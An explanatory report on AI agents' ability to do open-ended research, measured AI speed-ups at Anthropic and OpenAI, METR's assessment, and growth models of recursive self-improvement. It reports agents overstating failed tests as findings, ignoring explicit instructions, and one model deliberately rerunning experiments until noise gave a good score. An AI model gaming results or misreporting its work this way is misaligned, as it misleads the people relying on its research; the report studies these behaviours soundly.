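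In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a method they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for the language model, further credits for experiments and full access to the web. They could not look up the answers because the submissions were not yet public.

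The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers. The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, and both reviewers were confident in their verdicts. The agents had understood the questions and proposed approaches much like the authors' own, but they tested those approaches on small datasets they had picked by hand or generated. When an approach failed, they presented this as a finding, although the tests were too weak to support one. The reviewers wrote that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

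The agents were instructed to get reviews from other AI systems. Over dozens of rounds, their AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing results. Both had abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. They also ignored explicit rules about how long to spend exploring and how long the paper could be, so both papers would have failed the conference's technical requirements.

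Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Neither problem seems likely to explain such clear rejections, because the reviewers listed so many specific faults. To check whether the harness was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models might do better. In Prime Intellect's experiment, Opus 4.8 closed less than half as much of the human gap as Fable 5, though Opus's run was also much shorter.

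### OpenAI's private index

AI companies can test agents on their own unpublished research problems. OpenAI built its RSI Index from real tasks of this kind, which include making low-level code faster and improving another model, according to the company's description quoted in Zvi's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 16 points higher than GPT-5.5, a large gain between successive models, but outsiders cannot inspect the tasks, check how OpenAI grades and weights them, or find out how its researchers would score. It is also unclear how much of the index needs the kind of judgement that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

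OpenAI also described how Sol, given a short prompt, chose training settings, selected chips and ran the post-training script for a smaller model called Luna, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. OpenAI said that this saved researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the company's 81-page technical report on the models does not mention the work. In that report, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI concludes that none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Running an existing training process well is valuable engineering, but a model can do that and still do badly at InnovationEval, as Sol did.

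### Unclear scores, too little computing or weak judgement

One explanation for this pattern is that agents are good at whatever a program can score. Reinforcement learning needs a score, so developers have used it most heavily on code and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI found signs that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that tasks with harder-to-check answers may not have seen the same acceleration. Consistent with this, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check.

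The size of that gap is in dispute. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times those Google measured. Naam argues that test designers favour clear-cut tasks because they are easiest to score. But the benchmark lengths are estimates converted from a general capability index, not direct METR measurements. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, which would make the models look worse than they are.

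The agents also failed on InnovationEval, which had a clear score, so unclear scoring cannot be the whole explanation. In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviews served as a rough score and correctly showed that the papers were not good enough. The agents had evidence that they were falling short but did not find a way to improve. A lack of scores during training could still be the underlying cause, if it left models with little practice at recovering from a failed approach.

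Another possibility is that the agents had too little computing power. More computing power helps when each trial needs little of it. Fable 5 cut 280 steps from the speedrun recipe on its first day and another 284 over the following week or so, so the returns were falling but had not stopped. Fable 5 and Opus 5 led whether Prime Intellect compared models after equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal amounts of text written, so the stronger models were not simply running more experiments.

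Computing power explains much less about the other two tests. Both agents in the original shadow evaluations finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent and hours left, even though their instructions encouraged them to use what remained. In InnovationEval, each agent could use 3,000 chip-hours, whereas Fable 5's 8.7-day speedrun on eight chips took at most about 1,670. A fair comparison would also have to account for the compute each trial uses. Prime Intellect's trials in May averaged about 1.4 chip-hours, and post-training experiments probably use much more, so the InnovationEval agents may have had far fewer chances to learn from failure. But they used some of their trials to rerun the same method until it produced a good result by luck, and a larger budget would have allowed more of these reruns too.

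Even where extra computing helps, the money may be better spent on human labour. METR (2026) proposes measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become more cost-effective than agents at improving a system. It estimates very roughly that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs $2,500 in human labour. An agent can look impressive on a small budget, when easy improvements remain, but be less cost-effective than people on a large one.

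Poor judgement about what an experiment has shown and what to do next is the explanation that best fits the results. It appears in all the more open-ended tests. Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO, a method known to work, after a few bad results, much as the weaker models in the speedrun had discarded good ideas after one failure. The agents in the shadow evaluations made the opposite mistake and kept working on approaches that their reviewers had repeatedly criticised. METR saw Mythos 5 focus on the wrong measures of success in an open-ended research task. A clear score and fast trials make such mistakes less harmful, because the next result soon exposes them. With slow trials or no score, an agent can spend days working from a bad decision.

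Judgement involves several skills, and some are improving quickly. The best agents in the speedrun were careful about noise, while Fable 5 deliberately exploited it in InnovationEval. An agent may therefore know how to test a result properly and still not do it. Some failures in the shadow evaluations, such as exceeding the length limit, happened because agents didn't follow instructions. It is also unclear whether agents rarely produce new ideas because they can't, or because nobody has yet given them a setting where a new idea works better than adjusting old ones. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, which should show how much of the problem newer models have already overcome.

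## How much AI speeds up work inside the companies

Agents that do badly at open-ended research can still save researchers a lot of time, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much. These figures measure four things: how much code people produce, how many tasks each person finishes, how fast research advances, and how fast the models improve. A large gain in one can mean only a small gain in the next. An engineer who produces eight times as much code has probably not finished eight times as many tasks, because some of the code may be padding and the rest of the job still takes time. Finishing more tasks speeds up research only if the tasks matter and there are enough chips to test the resulting ideas. Models also improve because companies buy more chips and data every year, so faster research speeds up only part of their progress.

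Part of the loss is simple arithmetic. If a share f of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the speed of the whole job rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, speeding up one part of a project is limited in its effect by the time the other parts take. If coding takes up half of a project and becomes eight times as fast, the whole project becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8, times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed. At Anthropic, agents already produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

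*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering raises the overall pace of AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only one part of researchers' work, that work also needs computing power for experiments, and better algorithms account for only perhaps 60% to 80% of progress.

The gain on a single task can be especially misleading. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. But the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training.

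### Eight times as much code

Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merges rose from a few per cent before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. This share doesn't measure speed, because Claude could write every line while the engineers finished no more work than before. The amount of code merged per engineer per day is more informative. It was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026.

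Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code and not their quality. Some of the code went into work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were useful, but they did not bring Anthropic's research forward by four years, since nobody would have spent that time on them.

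In July 2026 Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the figure still implies a large gain. Kwa's simplest model treats a researcher's output Y as a combination of code C and all other work N:

Y = C^α · N^(1−α)

Here α is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of the values colleagues found reasonable, and assumes that AI does not speed up researchers' other work. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8.

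Amdahl's law gave a speedup of only 1.8 when coding made up the same half of the work. Kwa's model gives a higher figure because it lets extra code make up for a shortage of other work. For example, a researcher might test ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which to test. If code could not substitute for other work, researchers who used their time well would never have wanted more than twice as much code. Kwa therefore takes the eightfold rise as evidence that the extra code was worth having. The result barely changes under different assumptions about how easily one kind of work replaces the other.

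This argument depends on people dividing their time in the way that most helps research. They may instead write more code because it has become easy or enjoyable. Agents may also use more lines for the same job. In a 2025 trial by METR, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, with an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the increase in code by 1.8 leaves 4.4 times as much code, which would multiply output by about 2.1. Nate Rush, one of several people at METR who disagree with Kwa, suggested that the code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that around half of it might have very little value. In that case there would be about 2.7 times as much useful code, and output would be only 1.6 times as high.

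Kwa's reply on wordiness is fairly strong. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and more than tripled in the next six months. The newer models do not seem much wordier than the older ones, so wordiness can explain little of that later growth. Low-value code could explain more of it, because people have more reason to write such code as it becomes easier to produce. Kwa's central estimate is a gain of a factor of about 2.5. Anthropic could narrow the dispute by sampling old and new code and checking how much of each is used.

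The table extends the example to the growth in model capability. It uses the 2025 figure for wordiness, a split between labour and computing that Kwa takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and the midpoint of the 60% to 80% range for algorithms.

| Quantity | Multiple of the earlier level or pace | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code per person | 8 | Anthropic's figure |
| Useful code per person | 4.4 | Agents use 1.83 times as many lines for the same job |
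| Output per researcher | 2.1 | Half the work is coding, and the rest is no faster |
| Research progress | 1.5 | Output counts with an exponent of 0.55, and computing for experiments grows as before |
| Growth in model capability | 1.35 | Research supplies 70% of growth, and the rest continues at its old pace |

Nobody has measured these assumed values well, and different ones would noticeably raise or lower the result. But the example shows that code output can rise eightfold while models improve only about a third faster.

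### What staff say and what trials find

Several companies ask their staff how much faster AI makes them. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic finds this plausible but expects the true gain was somewhat lower. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that by November, staff were informally reporting a roughly 12-fold gain from the company's internal models.

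People who estimate how much AI speeds up their work have to guess how long the same work would have taken without it, and these guesses can be far off. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers could use AI only on a randomly chosen subset of their tasks. They believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower, so they overestimated the speedup by a factor of roughly 1.5.

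The trial used AI models from early 2025, so it doesn't show how AI affects developers now. *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's revised view from February 2026 that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did a year earlier. METR also warned that selection effects made its newer data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. For example, a trial would miss the cases where AI helps most if the developers who rely most on AI refuse to join because they might have to work without it, or if they withhold the tasks they would least like to do by hand.

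If staff at Anthropic overestimated by the same factor of 1.5, the median of 4 would become 2.7 and the 12-fold figure would become 8, which are still large gains. But the error may have grown, since people who no longer work without AI have less to compare with. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months.

A few very large answers can also pull an average well above the typical answer. If nine people answer 3 and a tenth answers 93, the average is 12. wunan, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, notes that heavy users in an earlier Anthropic survey reported a median gain of twofold and a mean of over threefold. Depending on how the question is worded, some people may also answer for the tasks they hand to Claude and others for their whole job, and some may count work they would never have done without it. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic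 risk report from February and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR's objections included the small sample, the coarse questions, the framing, and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

Random assignment avoids most of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each person to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two AI models, so the speed-up over working without AI could be much larger. On the other hand, the task had a clear score and fast trials, conditions in which agents do best.

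### Agent hours and experiments at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its researchers' agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI divided the agents' total running time into eight-hour days. That is about 25 hours of running time per person per day, which someone could reach by keeping three agents busy for a full shift. The figure does not measure useful work, because eight hours spent on a dead end count as much as eight hours spent solving a problem. OpenAI's count of researchers also includes people in support roles.

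Spending has the same limitation. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and the top tenth more than $7,000. These amounts are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, not its own costs. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes the growth in this use. The spending shows that researchers find agents worth using, at least when the company pays, but a tenfold rise in spending could come with a much smaller rise in output.

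OpenAI's claim to have built an automated research intern is more about ability than speed. How much time the system saves depends on how often it succeeds and how much checking it needs. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarises figures on this that OpenAI published two months after the claim. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. A researcher can hand over the training-run checks fairly safely but would have to watch the inference coding closely.

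The same November data may show a limit to these gains. According to *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026), a LessWrong post, researchers' use of agents had risen about tenfold since July and code per person about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. One possible explanation is a shortage of chips to run more experiments on. Better-chosen experiments could still speed up research even if their number does not grow. OpenAI had warned in September that the overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with its measures of activity, though it believed agents were meaningfully speeding up research.

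### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the growth of model capability comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI.

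METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index uses item response theory, a method that places models and tests on a common scale. In its usual form, a model of ability θ gets an expected score of

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − d)))

on a test of difficulty d, where a sets how steeply scores rise with ability. Because all the tests share one scale, the index can compare an old model with a new one even if they took different tests.

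METR estimated that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The table gives METR's main result and its alternatives.

| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
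| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The overall judgement compares the current pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025 and covers only well-specified tasks. It draws partly on evidence that METR could not publish. METR's team did not fully agree among themselves, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

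The estimated acceleration depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that an earlier Anthropic estimate was about 1.7 and that adding newer internal models raised it to 1.9. The data from public models alone could also fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the same growth rate before and after, but the internal models make that explanation hard to defend. However, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits quite well. If the jump had a one-time cause, such as a move to a larger kind of model, the lasting acceleration would be smaller than METR's main estimate.

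METR suggests two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look too fast, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The choice of tests could also affect the result. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's public index, which depends more on mathematics at the high end. Anthropic's index would then rise especially fast when models improve at coding, even if they improve more slowly elsewhere.

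Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturation, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. With *a* set to 1 in the formula, a rise in score from 50% to 53% corresponds to a gain in ability of 0.12, while a rise from 95% to 98% corresponds to 0.95. When scores are this high, a few wrongly marked questions can therefore move the estimate as much as a real improvement would. METR lists saturation among the weaknesses of its data.

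### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Models can improve faster for reasons other than the automation of AI research. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its public index sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time of the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Better training methods probably explain most of the speedup, since agents could do little research at the time. An acceleration of similar size in 2026 is therefore not proof that AI caused it.

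METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic's models would still be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

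A doubling is well above the 1.35 in the earlier worked example. The example may be lower because it used figures from the spring, and Anthropic's internal models have become more capable since. It also assumed that AI helps only with coding, while agents now plan experiments and interpret results as well. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates that a doubling of overall progress would need researchers to work very roughly ten times as fast. The index may also overstate the true gain.

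Outsiders cannot settle how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic because, according to METR, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its conclusions freely and disclose the redactions, but the public has to rely on its judgement more than METR would like.

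METR disclosed several facts that bear on that judgement. It took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of Claude, mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on that question.

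METR gives several reasons its estimate could be wrong, according to Bot Mutiny and to Chan and Huamani. The acceleration could be higher if Anthropic is closer to automating its research than the evidence suggests. It could be lower if factors other than AI matter more than METR thinks, or if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. The improvement may also be confined to tasks that a program or language model can grade, with much less progress on the messy tasks that take up a researcher's day. This last possibility deserves particular weight because agents have done far worse in tests where nobody could supply a clear score.

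Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling. The agreement between the two estimates is only limited confirmation, because both rest on much the same company data.

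People still do an essential part of the work. As METR understands it, AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that this could change soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

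## Whether faster research makes research faster still

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to, but that pace could rise further or fall back. A better model speeds up the research that produces the next one, but each improvement uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas are usually harder to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call acceleration self-sustaining when AI makes AI progress speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. They argue that even fully automated research could slow down if ideas became scarce fast enough, whereas I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

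### The growth model

The usual model adapts one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, which doubles when the same result takes half the computing power, and let R be the amount of research effort. The proportional growth rate of A is

growth rate = k · A^(−b) · R^l,

where k is a constant. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth that a given effort produces. The exponent l measures the returns to extra effort. It is usually below 1, because people who work on a problem at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. If l is 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times the effort.

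When people do all the research, growth slows unless the workforce keeps expanding. With b at 1 and l at 0.5, R has to quadruple every time A doubles to keep the growth rate steady. Economists have found a somewhat similar pattern in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress takes ever more research effort.

Automation changes the picture because R then depends on A. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. More efficient software gets more research out of the same chips, so R rises as A^a, and the formula becomes

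growth rate = k · A^(a·l − b).

Growth accelerates only if a·l exceeds b. If b is 1 and a·l is 1.2, a doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 13% less time. If a·l is instead 0.7, a doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, so the next doubling takes 23% longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes nine months.

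| a·l | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 2.6 months | 4.3 years |
| 1.0 | Same length | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 4.9 years | 22.7 years |

At 1.2, the doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into 5.8 years. Mathematicians call this a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally. Some limit would stop the doublings first, though the model could still be accurate for many doublings before it failed.

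In the simplest version a is 1, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many copies of an AI researcher. Growth then accelerates if l exceeds b. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites research suggesting that returns in software may be high enough for growth to accelerate, but describes the evidence as inconclusive.

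### Effective compute and its doubling time

Nine months is close to the recent doubling time of software efficiency on one measure. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled about nine and a half times in seven years. The measure covers only how well a small model predicts text, so it misses techniques that help only at larger scale and improvements to later stages of training.

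Effective compute combines software efficiency with the physical computing power used in training. Their growth rates add together, so effective compute grows faster than software efficiency alone. If physical computing power also doubled every nine months, effective compute would double every four and a half months. Researchers like effective compute because it measures hardware and software progress on one scale, but people do not always interpret it the same way. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, defined a threefold acceleration of AI progress in terms of growth in effective compute, but found signs that some participants had understood the question differently.

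### From a doubled pace to researchers ten times as fast

In November 2026 Cotra used effective compute to work out how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled the growth of capabilities. The calculation has three steps:

1. Capability depends on training compute and on software. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so software has to supply the whole increase. If software used to account for a share s of growth, it must now improve 1 + 1/s times as fast. Cotra's figure of 2.5 to 3 times corresponds to a share between two-thirds and a half. Cotra then widens the range to 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.
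2. Better software takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that progress rises with the square root of labour when compute for experiments grows as before. Software progress that is 2 to 3 times as fast then needs 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The gain from AI must therefore keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months at that pace, Cotra puts the necessary gain today at about 10, and says that substantially more or less is plausible.

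A tenfold gain in this sense is larger than the gain from having ten times as many researchers, because ten people working together have to coordinate and rarely get ten times as much done as one. It is as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passed. The result is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report, though such reports are weak evidence.

Redwood Research's best guess in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is that researchers working four times as fast would raise the pace of AI progress 1.75-fold. Cotra's first two steps would give a similar figure, 1.5 to 1.7. However, Redwood Research did not believe the gain was really fourfold and put it at about 1.55.

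Cotra calculates the gain needed to explain the present pace, and adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether the acceleration compounds depends on the exponents in the growth model, which nobody has measured well.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of this feedback loop from public data. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score, and calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated that the actual gain per point since coding agents arrived was 9%. Over ten points, a 9% gain multiplies productivity by 2.4, and a 15% gain multiplies it by four. By that estimate the loop was well short of the threshold, but the gain per point had been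 rising, and they did not rule out that it would reach the threshold soon.

That was in September, before METR's assessment. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), of the research group Forethought, re-examined each link in the loop in light of the assessment. A higher index score now seems to produce much more research labour than Davidson had thought. Extra labour seems to add slightly more to total research effort, and extra effort somewhat more to the index. Davidson concluded that an intelligence explosion had become more likely but that the evidence "could still go either way". Full automation would make progress much faster even if progress did not keep accelerating.

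Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, approaches the problem much as an epidemiologist would. An infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case, and Burtsev defines a similar reproduction number for improvements in AI:

R_AI = (research gain × share that gets through) / hardening.

The research gain is how much a small improvement could raise later research productivity. Only a share of it reaches the successor model, because some is lost in review, testing and integration. Hardening is the productivity lost as the remaining ideas get more difficult. R_AI is the gain that reaches the successor model divided by hardening. If an improvement could make later research 3% more productive, half of that gets through, and hardening is 1%, then R_AI is 1.5. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if R_AI is above 1 and fade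 if it is below 1. People can remain part of the process in either case.

In this model, hiring staff or buying chips speeds up progress without changing R_AI. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that the loop is self-sustaining, and a loop that has just crossed the threshold may look like ordinary acceleration for some time. Researchers can't use METR's estimate of a doubling to tell a self-sustaining loop from ordinary acceleration without separate evidence on research gains and hardening. Burtsev does not estimate R_AI for any real company.

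Data from a single company could also be misleading, because developers learn from one another. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from each other's. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, which is enough to sustain it.

The loop can extend beyond software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors whose advances help one another, in an economy where higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of research in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Automating that 5% matters because better chips ease the shortage of computing power, which a software-only model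 treats as fixed. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration on its own at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These percentages are judgements, and building factories takes much longer than writing software.

### Whether experiments will run short

The most disputed exponent is a, the amount of extra research effort that better software brings. Ideas need testing, and a million AI researchers who shared the same chips could soon run out of experiments to run. How much this matters depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let K be computing power for experiments and L be labour. If both matter equally at the start, research effort is

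F = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ is 1, this becomes √(KL), the rule Cotra used. In the table, K and L start at 1 and only labour increases. The conditions come from Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), converted to the exponents used here.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Condition for explosive growth |
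|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | b is negative, so ideas get easier to find |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | l/2 exceeds b |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | l exceeds b |

When σ is below 1, labour and experiments are complements, so a shortage of one limits the gains from adding more of the other. At σ = 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double research effort, so the loop soon stalls. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and more labour can keep making up for a shortage of experiments.

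Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this implies a σ of 2.58, which would allow an explosion if the returns to research were high enough. But the largest models also grew, so near-full-size experiments became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

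The two estimates support opposite conclusions, and the data, with only 27 yearly observations, are too poor to show which is right. Lacking better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much computing power on research as on training, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-full-size experiments therefore depends on this assumption, which makes the second estimate especially fragile.

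METR's assessment adds some evidence from a period when AI was doing much of the work. Davidson takes a doubled pace without faster growth in training compute as evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps. Under the assumptions behind the table, a σ of 0.5 would make even the low end of Cotra's range for software progress hard to reach. But Davidson finds a milder view more plausible, in which a shortage of computing power caps progress at several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to test that view.

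Companies might also learn more from small experiments. If a run a thousandth of the full size predicts what happens at full size, a company can test a thousand times as many ideas with the same computing power, and AI that improved such predictions would let it test even more. Small runs are less useful for methods that show their value only at large scale. Davidson thinks it possible that much of past software progress came from such methods. If so, software progress would slow down once training runs stopped growing.

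### Slow training runs

The growth model treats improvement as continuous, but a new AI system has to be trained before it can help with research. Ord calls the time one such cycle takes the generation time, and shows that a singularity is impossible unless this time approaches zero. Suppose each generation takes three months, and successive generations improve software efficiency 2-fold, 4-fold, 8-fold and 16-fold. After a year, software is 1,024 times as efficient. If the pattern continues, growth is faster than exponential, but A is still finite on every date. In the accelerating case at the start of this section, the twentieth doubling would take about 20 days, which is less time than many large training runs take.

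Burtsev finds a similar limit. If R_AI is 1.2 and an improvement takes six months to reach a working successor, the effects of that improvement can grow by at most 20% every six months, even with unlimited research capacity. At that rate, they would take almost two years to double.

Slow training is a better argument against a singularity than against dangerously fast progress, since a thousandfold gain in a year would be extraordinary even without a singularity. Developers can also shorten the time each round of improvement takes. A new harness needs no training run, so AIDE² could make several successive improvements within days. Changes to post-training are slower, but quicker than pre-training a new model. Ord expects a period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when developers can no longer cut the generation time.

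### Harder ideas and the tasks that are left

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad argues that the hypothesis requires sustained, accelerating growth, which is rare, and that its defenders haven't produced strong enough evidence for such a strong claim. The paper argues that good ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and energy and materials are limited. It also argues that intelligence tends to grow much more slowly than the inputs that drive it. For example, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady improvement in fields such as computer chess.

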